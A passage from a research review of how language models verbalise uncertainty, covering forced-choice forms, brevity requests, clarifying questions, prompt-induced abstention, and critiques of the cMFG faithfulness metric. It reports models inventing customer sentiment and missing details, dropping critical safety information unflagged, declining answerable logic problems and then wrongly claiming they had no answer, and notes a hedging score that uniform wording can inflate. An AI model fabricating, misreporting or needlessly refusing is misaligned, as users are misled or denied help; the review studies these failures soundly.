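| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98% | 90% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 55% | 58% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Phi-4 14B | 92% | 98% | 100% |

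GPT-5.5 almost never invented a reaction in prose, but it always did when a form required one. This is partly due to the form, since the only honest response was to refuse to fill it in. Haiku refused in all 40 trials and Opus in 39 of 53, which would cause errors in software that expects a completed form. But a completed form shows only "mixed" in the sentiment field, with no sign that the model had no information to base it on.

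A related test with customer support tickets shows more clearly that it matters whether the answer format leaves room for doubt. The tickets described a phone call that nobody had transcribed, and the form asked for the customer's sentiment and a quotation. The sentiment field accepted only words from a list, and in all 20 trials GPT-5.5 chose one, such as "frustrated". The quotation field accepted any text, and in the same replies the model wrote there that no quote was available instead of inventing one.

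Offering "insufficient evidence" as an option stopped GPT-5.5 from inventing reactions and mostly stopped Opus, but not the others. All nine open models still invented reactions in 60% to 100% of trials. An instruction not to infer sentiment worked well in prose, but with the required form it had no effect on four of the six models Usman tested. Most of the figures come from only 40 trials, those for the instruction come from 10 per model, and the examples came from templates. The differences for GPT-5.5 are too large to be due to chance, but the exact rates might not hold for other kinds of form. Sonnet, for instance, invented the crowd's mood in 90% of trials with the required form but never invented anything about the silent customer.

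Requests for a brief answer are much more common than forms. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions based partly on satire and other unreliable material. One question was which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election, although no country had such a plan. Some prompts told the model to answer questions, and others told it to answer them briefly. The request for brevity significantly reduced resistance to misinformation in 11 of the 17 models, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that a short answer leaves too little room to explain what is wrong with the question. They also tested requests to software tools. When a user left out a required detail, models tended to invent it instead of holding back the request.

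A user's stated preference for brevity can also affect answers to questions the user did not have in mind when stating it. *Remembered as Brief* (Cahyono, 2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions about matters such as health, money and safety. In one condition, the model's stored notes about the user included a preference for short, simple answers. That note raised the share of answers missing a critical piece of information from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 7% to 23% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna. Depending on the model, between 78% and 96% of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

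Twenty of the decisions depended on the user's priorities, such as whether to fly or take the train to Edinburgh with two young children. Without the stored preference, the models almost always set out the considerations on each side. With it, Gemini simply picked an option in 38% of answers and DeepSeek in 33%, but GPT-6 Luna did so in only 3%. Short answers can still include important qualifications. For example, when asked where to run a generator, Gemini kept the safety warning about distance in a 23-word answer.

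There is still little direct evidence on how brevity affects hedging. Le Jeune and colleagues measured false content and Cahyono measured missing information, but neither counted hedges or compared one-word answers with full sentences. These experiments do not establish that models drop a "possibly" for the same reason they drop a warning, though it is reasonable to expect that they do.

### Guessing, hedging or asking

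When a user leaves something out, the best reply is often a question. Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, tested how often models ask one. They took 142 factual questions and wrote a second version of each that removed the main person or thing it was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" Five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, answered both versions, so each question served as its own comparison. This was the outcome across all five:

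| Outcome | Complete question | Subject removed |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 59.9% | 31.8% |
| Wrong answer | 38.5% | 34.5% |
| Asked or declined | 1.7% | 33.7% |

For about a third of the incomplete questions, the models asked for more information or declined to answer. They answered the rest. The share of all questions answered wrongly hardly fell, because the error rate among the answers they gave rose from 39% to 52%. Some incomplete questions still contained enough clues to identify the answer, which helps explain why so many answers were right.

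The models' wording rarely showed that they had guessed what the question was about. Sadi and colleagues found hedges in 27% of wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22% of wrong answers to complete ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 27 of 471 answers to incomplete questions stated an assumption or mentioned that something was missing. Stating the assumption, as in "If you mean Geronimo, he was an Apache", would have let the user correct a wrong guess.

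Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64% against 40%), but the wording distinguished right answers from wrong ones only slightly better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.56. The experiment may make the models look worse than they are. Its prompt told them to answer "accurately and concisely", which may have discouraged both hedges and stated assumptions. Sadi and colleagues also grouped "likely" with plain statements and counted only words such as "I think" and "might" as hedges, so some of the answers they call unhedged did signal doubt.

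Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, found far fewer clarifying questions. They tested ten older models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. "Who played Annie?", for example, has different answers for the films of 1982, 1999 and 2014. No model asked for clarification on more than about 5% of the ambiguous questions. The models' age may partly explain why this is so far below the third that Sadi and colleagues found, but the questions also differ, since "Who played Annie?" looks complete while "this chief" obviously refers to someone the user has not named.

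When Su and Cardie asked the models to judge whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise ambiguity but do not show it. That is probably partly true, but the figures overstate how well the models recognise ambiguity, because many of them also labelled a large share of the clear questions ambiguous. A model that calls most questions ambiguous will catch most of the ambiguous ones even if it can barely tell them from clear ones. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made their answers more accurate, but they asked even fewer clarifying questions.

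Newer models do not always ask for clarification more often. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports experiments in which a partner told a model which piece to place. When the pieces were described in text, GPT-4.1 asked for clarification in 1.6% of turns, GPT-5 in 23.8% and the later GPT-5.5 in 8.8%. The models ranked in the same order with images. A lower rate is not necessarily worse, since a model that understands more instructions needs to ask less. The questions also need to come at the right time. With images, GPT-5 asked twice as often on turns where the partner's instruction had led the original worker to place the wrong piece as on other turns (22.3% against 11.1%), but with text there was no significant difference.

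In *Act or Clarify?* (2026), participants chose how to reply to a customer whose preferences were more or less clear. They chose a clarifying question more often when they were less sure what the customer wanted and when there were more options to list. A good test of a model should therefore include complete requests as well as vague ones. *CLEAT* (2026) does this for a model trained to ask for missing details. The model asked for details on 85.6% of the vague instructions and made the right decision on 84% of all instructions. Other methods in the comparison asked at similar rates but differed quite a bit in how often they made the right decision, so the rate of asking alone is a poor measure of judgment.

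### Abstaining when there is an answer

A model can also decline questions that it could have answered. This seems to be fairly rare in free text. Kirichenko and colleagues found that when models abstained, it was generally appropriate, and the models that Sadi and colleagues tested answered over 98% of the complete questions. Declining answerable questions becomes much more common when the prompt offers abstention as an option, as Moon showed by adding a line to prompts that did this.

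Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, argue that offering models the option to abstain can itself cause them to abstain. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems that state some facts and ask whether a conclusion is true or false. All the problems in the main test had a definite answer. When the researchers added "Unknown" as a third option, the models chose it 34.5% of the time on average, and their accuracy fell by about 20 percentage points. Adding the same option to multiple-choice questions with four answers had little effect.

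When the researchers then replaced "Unknown" with an unrelated word, such as "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose that word almost as often. In one reply, a model said it could not determine the answer and would use "Cerulean" to express its uncertainty. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that models imitate the outward pattern of abstention instead of expressing real doubt. But a simpler explanation also fits the reply. The model may have been unsure and used the only option that could express it.

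The strongest evidence for an artefact comes from removing the "Unknown" option again. When the models had to choose between true and false on the problems they had declined, they got about 66% right. Guessing would give 50%, so they could work out some of the answers. They would also score about 66% if they could solve only a third of these problems and guessed on the rest. Before "Unknown" was available, the models had got about 79% right on the full set, so the problems they declined were harder for them than average. Their abstentions therefore reflected some real doubt, although the option also made them decline too readily.

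Other results point to both causes. The models chose "Unknown" more often on problems that required more steps, as they should if they were less sure of the answers. But they sometimes also chose it on more than 20% of problems with only one to three steps. They chose it much more often on a separate set of problems that could not be settled. Ling and colleagues tested four sizes of Gemma 4 and found that post-training greatly increased needless abstention in the two smaller models but had much less effect on the two larger ones. The problem may therefore be less serious in the largest current systems.

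Asking a model why it abstained does not help distinguish the causes. When Ling and colleagues offered the models a choice between "I was unable to solve it" and "the problem has no answer", the models chose the second at least 94.6% of the time, although all of these problems had answers. An "Unknown" can therefore mislead a user about both the model and whether the question has an answer.

Earlier messages in a conversation can also change how often models abstain. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026), models received search results that neither supported nor contradicted a claim. When the assistant had confidently stated the claim in an earlier turn, Gemma abstained 32 percentage points less often than without the claim. When the user had insisted on it, gpt-oss abstained 41 points more often. But the insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and saying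 that the evidence does not confirm it would count as abstention, so the increase may be a sensible response to a different question.

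## Experiments that compare wording with the stability of the answer

When a question depends on what a model learned in training, experimenters cannot remove the necessary fact, but they can ask the question many times and check whether replies are worded less confidently when the answers vary. Yona and colleagues proposed this test in 2024, and Liu and colleagues extended it to more models and more kinds of question in *MetaFaith*.

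### How the measurement works

The procedure produces two numbers for every claim in a reply. A second language model, the judge, splits the reply into assertions and strips out the hedges, so "Obama is an American politician, possibly born in 1961" becomes one assertion about his profession and one about his year of birth. The judge then rates how decisively the reply states each one. In *MetaFaith*, the judge is Gemini 2.0 Flash, and its prompt contains rated examples. A sentence saying that someone was "probably born in Épinal" is rated 0.689, and "The answer is 100" is rated 1.0.

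To get the second number, the researchers put the question to the model another 20 times, and the judge checks each new reply against each assertion. Yona and colleagues count the replies that contradict the assertion. Liu and colleagues count those that are consistent with it and give half credit where the judge cannot tell. The resulting share of agreement is the model's confidence in the assertion, and the score for the reply is

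faithfulness = 1 − average of |decisiveness − confidence| over its assertions

Suppose a model says without hedging that Obama was born in 1961, and 8 of the 20 further replies agree. Decisiveness is 1.0 and confidence is 0.4, so the gap is 0.6 and the faithfulness is 0.4. If the model hedged the same answer to a decisiveness of 0.4, it would score 1.0. If it hedged too much, to a decisiveness of only 0.1, it would score 0.7. Obama was in fact born in 1961, but that doesn't affect any of these scores.

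Because the gaps are averaged over assertions, a doubtful date lowers faithfulness less when the reply also contains safe facts. If the model adds that Obama is an American politician, and all 20 replies agree, the two gaps are 0 and 0.6, and the faithfulness rises to 0.7.

Liu and colleagues give examples from GPT-4o-Mini, which they had told to hedge if it was uncertain. Asked who produced the film *Yuva*, it answered "A.R. Rahman." This was wrong, and the answer's decisiveness was 1.0 although the model's confidence was only 0.40. Several further replies named Mani Ratnam, an accepted answer, and two of those were hedged. A user who asked once could therefore have received either a flat wrong answer or a hedged right one. Asked who wrote the screenplay of *Partner*, the model replied "Uncertain, but maybe Kumaar", and its further replies named about a dozen other people. That answer was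 also wrong, but it was quite faithful because its decisiveness of 0.25 was close to the model's confidence of 0.10.

The method handles abstentions poorly. Both studies exclude replies that give no answer, because they contain no assertion to check. In the experiments of Yona and colleagues, these made up 1% of replies to a plain question and 10% when the prompt asked for hedges. But some abstentions are still scored. When Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-Mini who wrote *The New Troy*, it replied that the author was uncertain and that the title might refer to several works. The reply was much the same nearly every time, so it scored 1.0 for confidence and 0.35 for decisiveness. Liu and colleagues present this as a mismatch between tentative wording and high confidence. It looks more like a consistent abstention, which would be sensible if the model had not learned that Alexandre Dumas was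 the author.

### From single replies to a score for the model

Yona and colleagues sort a model's replies into ten equal bins by confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and then average the ten results. This conditional mean faithful generation score (cMFG) gives a handful of unstable answers as much weight as hundreds of stable ones. With a simple average over all questions, the score of a model that never hedges would equal its average confidence, so a model with very stable answers could score 0.95 without ever expressing doubt.

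Yona and colleagues say a model would get the baseline score of 0.5 either by always sounding certain or by choosing its level of decisiveness at random. If confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1, a model that never hedges scores 0.5. But random decisiveness scores about 0.67, because two numbers picked at random between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average. Choosing at random would give 0.5 only if the options were complete certainty and complete doubt, each equally likely.

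A model can do better still by using the same tone for everything. If every answer has decisiveness d, the score is

cMFG = 1 − (d² + (1 − d)²) ÷ 2

The table applies this to a few styles. The values for the two phrases come from a survey of how people interpret them, which Liu and colleagues also use.

| Wording | Decisiveness | cMFG |
|---|---|---|
| Never hedges | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| "Almost certain" on every answer | 0.92 | 0.57 |
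| Random tone | 0 to 1 | 0.67 |
| "Probably" on every answer | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Half-certain tone on every answer | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Wording that always matches confidence | varies | 1.00 |

The last row is the only one where a reader can learn from the wording which answers are shaky. A model whose wording has nothing to do with its confidence can therefore score anywhere up to 0.75. Liu and colleagues read the scores more generously, saying that models scoring below 0.5 do worse than a random level of decisiveness would, but by this arithmetic so does a model that scores 0.6. Yona, Geva and Matias warn that a model that hedges uniformly provides no signal, yet a model can raise its cMFG score by doing so.

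Later criticism of cMFG has focused instead on how it scores models that use only part of the confidence range. Many models do this, according to *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026). If a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1.0, six of the ten bins are empty, and the score depends on the value researchers assign to them. If they assign 0.5 to each, for example, a perfectly faithful model would score only 0.70.

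Gani and colleagues propose a version called cMFG\*, which covers only the range of confidence that the model uses. Each bin holds the same number of replies and is weighted by its width. This deals with the empty bins but can make the constant-tone problem worse. Suppose a model's confidence runs evenly from 0.6 to 0.9. It scores 0.925 if it always sounds 0.75 certain, and 0.75 if it never hedges. Scores on the two versions are therefore not comparable, and a model may reach a cMFG\* of 0.75 without adjusting its wording to its confidence.

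None of these papers compares its results with the score that a constant tone would get. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) come close in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* when they note that such measures do not penalize repeated hedges, but their concern is varied and natural style. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) proposes a different measure, Faithfulness Divergence, which treats the confidence that a phrase conveys as a spread of values instead of a single number. cMFG is still used, including in Liu and Cohan's work on individual hedges.

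A simple safeguard is to report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence alongside cMFG, because a constant tone has no correlation with confidence and a random one has a correlation close to zero.

### Short answers

Yona and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and three sizes of Gemini. The questions came from PopQA, which includes many obscure people and works, and Natural Questions, a collection of real user queries. The basic prompt asked for a succinct answer of at most one sentence. With this prompt, none of the models hedged, even though no model's average confidence on PopQA was above about 0.8. Their cMFG scores were between 0.52 and 0.57, as expected for unhedged answers.

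Telling the models to give a less specific answer when unsure made almost no difference. Telling Gemini Ultra to hedge when unsure raised its score on PopQA from 0.54 to 0.70, but on Natural Questions only from 0.54 to 0.59. Adding four worked examples brought its PopQA score back down to 0.53, although the same kind of examples helped GPT-4. Yona and colleagues plotted decisiveness against confidence for two of the best combinations and found only a weak relationship. The models hedged some stable answers and stated some unstable ones without hedging. The higher scores therefore seem to come more from hedging more overall than from hedging the unstable answers in particular.

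*MetaFaith* covers 16 models from 2024 and early 2025, with up to 72 billion parameters among those of known size. Liu and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of ten datasets in subjects such as general knowledge, science, mathematics and common sense. They asked each question without mentioning uncertainty and then with four different one-sentence requests to express it. One request was to convey confidence "as a human would". They later tried longer prompts, which the last column of this table covers for six of the models:

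| Model | No request | Best simple request | Metacognitive prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.52 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

Without a request, the averages for all 16 models ranged from 0.36 to 0.54, and the models often gave no hedges. With the best simple request, the averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.62. This second range is slightly inflated because Liu and colleagues chose the best wording for each model and dataset after seeing the scores. No single wording worked best for every model and dataset. Larger models did only slightly better than smaller ones in the same family.

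The correlations are more discouraging than the cMFG scores. For 14 of the 16 models, the correlation between decisiveness and confidence was too weak to distinguish from zero. The exceptions were an early stage of Tulu 3, at 0.40, and the base model Llama 3.1 8B, at 0.65. But that base model had one of the lower cMFG scores under the best request, at 0.53, so the two measures can rank models differently. However, Liu and colleagues calculated these correlations from averages over whole datasets. Within each dataset, a model could have hedged the answers it was less confident in and still shown no correlation across datasets, so the plots by Yona and colleagues are more direct evidence of whether models do this.

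Some individual scores are too low for bad wording alone to explain. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini both scored 0.00 on HaluEval, which asks whether a given answer contains a hallucination, and Tulu 3 70B scored 0.13 on the multiple-choice exam MMLU. A model that always chose the worst possible wording, sounding certain when its confidence was below 0.5 and completely unsure when it was above, would still score about 0.25 if its confidence covered the full range. Lower scores are possible only when some confidence bins are empty. Differences between models in *MetaFaith* therefore partly reflect where their confidence fell.

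This also affects the claim that post-training helps. Liu and colleagues report that Tulu 3 8B became progressively more faithful over three stages of post-training. Its average under the best request rose from 0.52 to 0.53 and then 0.55, but without a request it stayed at 0.40 and then fell to 0.38. These changes are small compared with the distortion a few empty bins can cause.

### Prompts that describe self-awareness

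Liu and colleagues then compared 12 elaborate prompts with a simple request, using five models and three sets of factual questions. Step-by-step instructions and worked examples with reasoning were among the best, and raised average scores by up to 0.08 over the simple request. Another prompt told the model to picture itself as a light bulb that dims when it is unsure. A prompt that gave the model a shy personality slightly lowered the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini.

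*MetaFaith* is named after its method, which draws on metacognition, the awareness of one's own thinking. The main prompts describe the model as having a precise sense of its own uncertainty. They also list hedges with the probability each conveys, such as "highly likely" at 0.87 and "about even" at 0.51. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 20 versions, which all worked about equally well. Across 14 models, the average cMFG was between 0.63 and 0.69.

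To find out which part of the prompt mattered, Liu and colleagues tested the parts separately on PopQA. These are the scores for GPT-4o-Mini:

| Prompt | cMFG |
|---|---|
| Simple request to hedge | 0.57 |
| With the list of hedges | 0.68 to 0.69 |
| With the description of self-awareness | 0.72 |
| With both | 0.75 |

Either part alone produced most of the gain. The list may have succeeded partly because the judge's rated examples use almost the same figures for "probably", "about even" and "we doubt" as the list does, since both draw on the same survey. A model that follows the list therefore uses hedges on the same scale the judge uses to rate them. Teaching this scale is reasonable, since the survey records how people understand the words, but a model can learn it without getting any better at detecting its own uncertainty.

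The averages of 0.63 to 0.69 are also all below the 0.71 that a model could get by putting "probably" before every answer, if its confidence covered the full range. Liu and colleagues don't report the correlation between decisiveness and confidence under the new prompts, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from hedging the answers in which the models had less confidence. Part of Gemini's gain came from a single dataset, HaluEval, where its score rose from 0.00 with a simple request to 0.68 with the metacognitive prompts. Its average rose from 0.53 to 0.65 with HaluEval included, and from 0.59 to 0.65 without it.

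A comparison by human readers is better evidence that the prompts were useful. Three graduate students compared 120 pairs of reply sets. Each set contained three replies from the same model to the same question, so the students could see whether the answer changed between replies. They judged which set conveyed the model's confidence more helpfully and reliably, and 83% of the time they preferred replies produced with the metacognitive prompts to those produced with a simple request. The students worked with language models professionally, and ordinary users, who see one reply, might not have noticed the difference.

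Liu and colleagues conclude that the prompts largely preserve accuracy. Accuracy rose for nine of the 14 models, and for four others it fell by three or four percentage points. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, several of whom also worked on *MetaFaith*, later wrote that metacognitive prompting degrades accuracy and gave this as one reason to train models instead.

### Does factual calibration help the wording?

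Liu and colleagues used four models and four datasets to test whether three methods for making confidence match accuracy also improve the hedges. Two of the methods seemed to make the hedges much worse. The scores with a simple request to hedge were between 0.51 and 0.62. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a model's probabilities by a single factor, changed them by less than 0.1 in either direction. The scores fell to between 0.10 and 0.17 with Shifting Attention to Relevance (SAR), which estimates uncertainty from the probabilities of the most relevant tokens, and to between 0.17 and 0.29 with Fact-and-Reflection (FaR), which has the model first state relevant facts and reflect on them.

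SAR produces a new confidence estimate without changing the reply, so a low score means that the wording fits that estimate badly, and probably not that the wording got worse. All the SAR scores and most of the FaR scores are also below 0.25, which again suggests empty bins. FaR does change what the model writes, so it could do real harm, but the size of the drop does not reliably show how much. It is safer to conclude that improving the calibration of a confidence estimate does not automatically improve the model's choice of words.

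Liu and colleagues also compared faithful and factual calibration across datasets. For all 16 models, a higher cMFG tended to go with a worse Brier score, though the relationship was often too weak to rule out chance. This may be because hard questions produce more wrong answers and a wider spread of confidence, which fills more of the bins.

### Reasoning models

When a reasoning model gets the same question again, it works through different steps, so researchers have nothing to match a given step against. Gani and colleagues therefore give the model the question and everything it wrote before that step, and let it continue ten times. A small judge model then counts how many continuations are consistent with the original step. Because this takes a lot of computing, they check at most 20 steps per answer. A larger judge model rates how decisive each step sounds.

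They compare this measure of confidence with two others. DeepConf uses the probabilities of the five most likely tokens at each point and is high when one of them is much more likely than the rest. Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) combines token probabilities with the model's internal activity and carries uncertainty about earlier steps into later ones.

The study covers seven models and five datasets, which include competition mathematics, expert-level science, legal questions and short mystery-like stories. The main results concern QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-8B, a small model trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. These are their average cMFG\* scores without any request to hedge:

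| Measure of confidence | DeepSeek-R1-8B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities (DeepConf) | 0.784 | 0.759 |
| Internal activity (RCC) | 0.771 | 0.734 |
| Repeated continuations | 0.660 | 0.674 |

DeepSeek-R1-8B is more faithful by two of the measures and less faithful by the third. The correlation between decisiveness and confidence over whole answers was 0.63 with DeepConf but 0.10 with repeated continuations. In one example, QwQ-32B considered whether a sentence from a court opinion overruled an earlier decision. Its reasoning contained the words "I'm uncertain" and had an average decisiveness of 0.565. Its confidence was 0.676 by DeepConf, 0.726 by RCC and 0.880 by repeated continuations. The faithfulness of the same text was 0.87, 0.75 or 0.62, depending on the measure.

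Gani and colleagues suggest that models may have no single signal of uncertainty to put into words. The disagreement also matters for the earlier studies, which each relied on repeated answers alone. Liu and colleagues had tried other measures on short answers, but left them out of the main experiments because they matched the wording poorly. When GPT-4o-Mini answered PopQA questions without being asked to hedge, its cMFG was 0.50 with repeated answers, 0.48 with the probability it gave to its answer being true, and 0.31 with a percentage it stated itself. Choosing the measure that best fits the wording tends to make models look more faithful, so the finding that they do badly is fairly safe, but the exact size of the shortfall depends on the measure.

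Training a model to reason made its wording less faithful in one controlled comparison. Gani and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with versions that other researchers had trained on reasoning from DeepSeek-R1. On graduate-level questions, the Llama model's decisiveness fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its DeepConf confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.79. Its cMFG\* fell from 0.80 to 0.60. The Qwen model's DeepConf confidence fell from 0.91 to 0.82, but its decisiveness fell much further, from 0.96 to 0.58. Both trained models wrote far more, with more hesitation and self-correction. Their wording expressed too much doubt, whereas the usual problem with short answers is that they express too little.

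The effect varies with the type of reasoning training. DeepSeek-R1-8B and Qwen3-8B share a base model but were trained to reason in different ways. On Humanity's Last Exam, DeepSeek-R1-8B scored 0.785 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.546, because Qwen3-8B combined very high DeepConf confidence with much more hesitant wording.

All these figures describe the reasoning, which many users never read, so they give little evidence about whether reasoning models hedge in their final answers. A phrase like "Wait, but maybe" can help a model start checking a step even when it has little doubt about that step. Hesitant reasoning can also lead to a firm conclusion, as in the court opinion example, and Kirichenko and colleagues likewise found more uncertainty in the reasoning than in the answers.

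The same limit applies to its finding about prompts. Gani and colleagues asked the two main models to express uncertainty in their reasoning, with and without a metacognitive prompt from *MetaFaith*. On average, neither version had much effect on cMFG\*. On competition mathematics, the combined prompt raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-8B from 63% to 77% but changed its cMFG\* by less than 0.01 on all three measures. The prompts clearly affected how the model worked. But the metacognitive prompt is mainly a request for hedges in the answer, which the researchers did not score separately, so it may have improved the answers in ways that this test could not detect.

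### Can a judge model rate tone?

Every result so far depends on the judge's ratings of decisiveness. To check them, Liu and colleagues added hedges to 300 short answers and compared the judge's ratings with the average certainty that people in the survey had assigned to each hedge. The correlation was 0.67 for these answers and 0.68 for 800 longer texts that people had rated directly. At these correlations, the judge's ratings account for a little under half of the variation in human ratings.

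Yona and colleagues' 2024 scoring method did much worse on the short answers, with a correlation of 0.21. Their own check of 100 hedged answers, which used a different judge model, had found general agreement with the same survey. The 2024 results on prompted hedging may therefore be noisier than they first appeared.

Gani and colleagues used a newer judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and got a correlation of 0.88 on short answers but only 0.63 on longer texts. The lower figure is more relevant to their study, since a paragraph of reasoning is very different from a one-line answer containing "probably". Even the higher figure may be somewhat inflated, because the judge's prompt includes rated examples of several hedges from the survey used in the check.

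The ratings can also depend on how many texts the model rates at once. The ratings from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a cheaper model, had a correlation of 0.44 when it rated short answers one at a time and 0.83 when it rated 20 at once. On longer texts, its ratings were worse when it rated 20 at once.

The judge's errors make any real link between wording and confidence look weaker than it is, so they may account for part of the weak correlations. They probably don't explain why models seem so decisive when they aren't asked to hedge. A bare answer such as "Timothy Findley" contains no hedge to misjudge, and Yona and colleagues found no hedges at all in such answers. Judges also seem to be better at comparing answers than at rating tone. When Yona and colleagues labelled 100 examples themselves, the resulting confidence scores correlated at 0.97 with the judge's.

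### Stable but wrong answers

Repeated answers measure how consistent a model is, but a model can consistently make the same mistake. In a story that Gani and colleagues use as an example, Emily moves a logbook from the passenger cabin of a plane to the cockpit dashboard. The question is where Charles would look for it. The right answer is the passenger cabin, because the logbook belongs there and Charles did not see Emily move it.

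QwQ-32B wrongly concluded in three steps that Charles would look on the dashboard because the logbook was now there. All the continuations agreed with its steps, which gave it a confidence of 1.0. DeepSeek-R1-8B took 147 steps to work out what Charles knew and got the right answer, with a confidence of 0.535. At least in this case, the measure gave the better reasoning the lower confidence. A simple misreading is easier to repeat than long, careful reasoning, which can continue in many ways at each point.

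Yona, Geva and Matias accept that a faithful "I am confident" means only that the model would probably give the same answer again. Few readers would understand it that way. If QwQ-32B had hedged its answer about the logbook, its tone on Charles's whereabouts would have been more appropriate for the reader, but its faithfulness score would have been lower.

The amount of agreement also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a less likely token. At a temperature of zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely token, so 20 replies would be almost identical and every answer would seem certain. Liu and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0, and Gani and colleagues used 0.8 for the continuations. Liu and colleagues leave the effect of temperature to future research. They also report using beam search to obtain the extra replies. Beam search looks for the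 most probable sequences instead of drawing them at random, so the share of replies that agree may differ from what a user would see by asking 20 times.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* compares several confidence signals for rewriting answers with suitable hedges, and finds that one based on repeated sampling is the most robust. However, this signal takes a lot of computation, because the model has to answer each question many times to hedge one reply.

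## Studies of what single hedging words convey

The usefulness of scores such as cMFG depends on what readers understand by each hedge. If a judge model counts "likely" as 70% and a reader takes it to mean 90%, an answer can score well for faithfulness and still mislead that reader. A model might also use "likely" differently from people but consistently, and a reader who knew how the model used the word could still learn something from it.

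### What people mean by probability words

Much of the research on hedges goes back to the linguist George Lakoff. He argued in 1973 that everyday concepts have vague boundaries, which hedges can make fuzzier or less fuzzy (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026, *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*). In "a penguin is sort of a bird", for example, "sort of" describes how well penguins fit the category, and the speaker may have no doubts about penguins. "Probably", by contrast, shows how far the speaker is committed to a claim.

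Psychologists have studied words like "probably" by asking people what probability each one conveys. For "likely", the average answer in a 1967 study by Lichtenstein and Newman was 72%. In a 1982 study by Beyth-Marom, the middle half of the answers ranged from 55% to 85%. In 2022, Vogel and colleagues pooled the results of many such studies.

Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, merged these three sources with a fourth, by Wesson and Pulford, into a table of 115 expressions with an average of 336 ratings each. The table gives averages but not how much people disagreed. Liu and Cohan give the spread for "likely" and "almost certain" from a separate survey, but have no figures for "maybe" or "possible".

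| Word | Average in the merged table | Number of ratings | Middle half of answers in the separate survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Maybe" | 0.45 | 670 | no figure |
| "Possible" | 0.464 | 2,663 | no figure |
| "Likely" | 0.655 | 2,227 | 0.65 to 0.75 |
| "Almost certain" | 0.92 | 782 | 0.90 to 0.98 |

An average such as 0.464 for "possible" is hard to interpret without knowing the spread. Most people may take the word to mean a chance a little under 50%, or some may take it to mean only "not ruled out" while others take it to mean a fairly good chance.

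Small differences in the merged table mean little, partly because the studies asked different questions. Lichtenstein and Newman collected probabilities, while Wesson and Pulford used a scale from 1 to 7, which Duan and colleagues rescaled to 0 to 1. For example, "absolutely certain" has a value of 0.92, lower than "certain" at 0.962. "Don't know" has a value of 0.43, almost the same as "maybe", although a model that replies "I don't know" has given no answer to be confident in.

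### Ratings of whole answers

A list of fixed phrases can't cover the many ways models express doubt, so Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of complete answers in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*. GPT-5, Grok-3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered 200 SimpleQA questions at five requested levels of confidence, from certainty to a refusal to answer. Crowdworkers rated how confident 10,000 of these answers sounded on a scale from 0 to 100, with five ratings per answer.

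Tao and colleagues discarded most of the 50,000 ratings. They first picked out the workers who had followed an instruction to give refusals a score of 0, and calculated the mean and standard deviation of these workers' ratings at each level of confidence. They then discarded any worker's rating that was more than one standard deviation from the mean. This left 12,762 ratings, and only 1,622 answers still had the required three ratings.

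If everyone had rated like the careful workers, and the ratings had followed a bell curve, the filter would have kept about two thirds of them instead of a quarter. It surely removed some careless ratings, but it also removed honest disagreement, so the dataset shows a typical reading of each phrase and not how much readers differ. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that people could reasonably rate "I believe the answer is apple" at either 30% or 70%.

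The researchers used discarded ratings to train a small model that converts a sentence into a confidence score. Its typical error on the 1,622 answers was about 7 points out of 100. GPT-5's error was about 14 points with a simple prompt and about 17 with the prompt that Yona and colleagues had used to rate decisiveness. The small model had the advantage of learning from the same crowd of workers, but a version trained only on the confidence levels requested from the models, with no human ratings, was still off by only about 9 points.

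### Differences between languages

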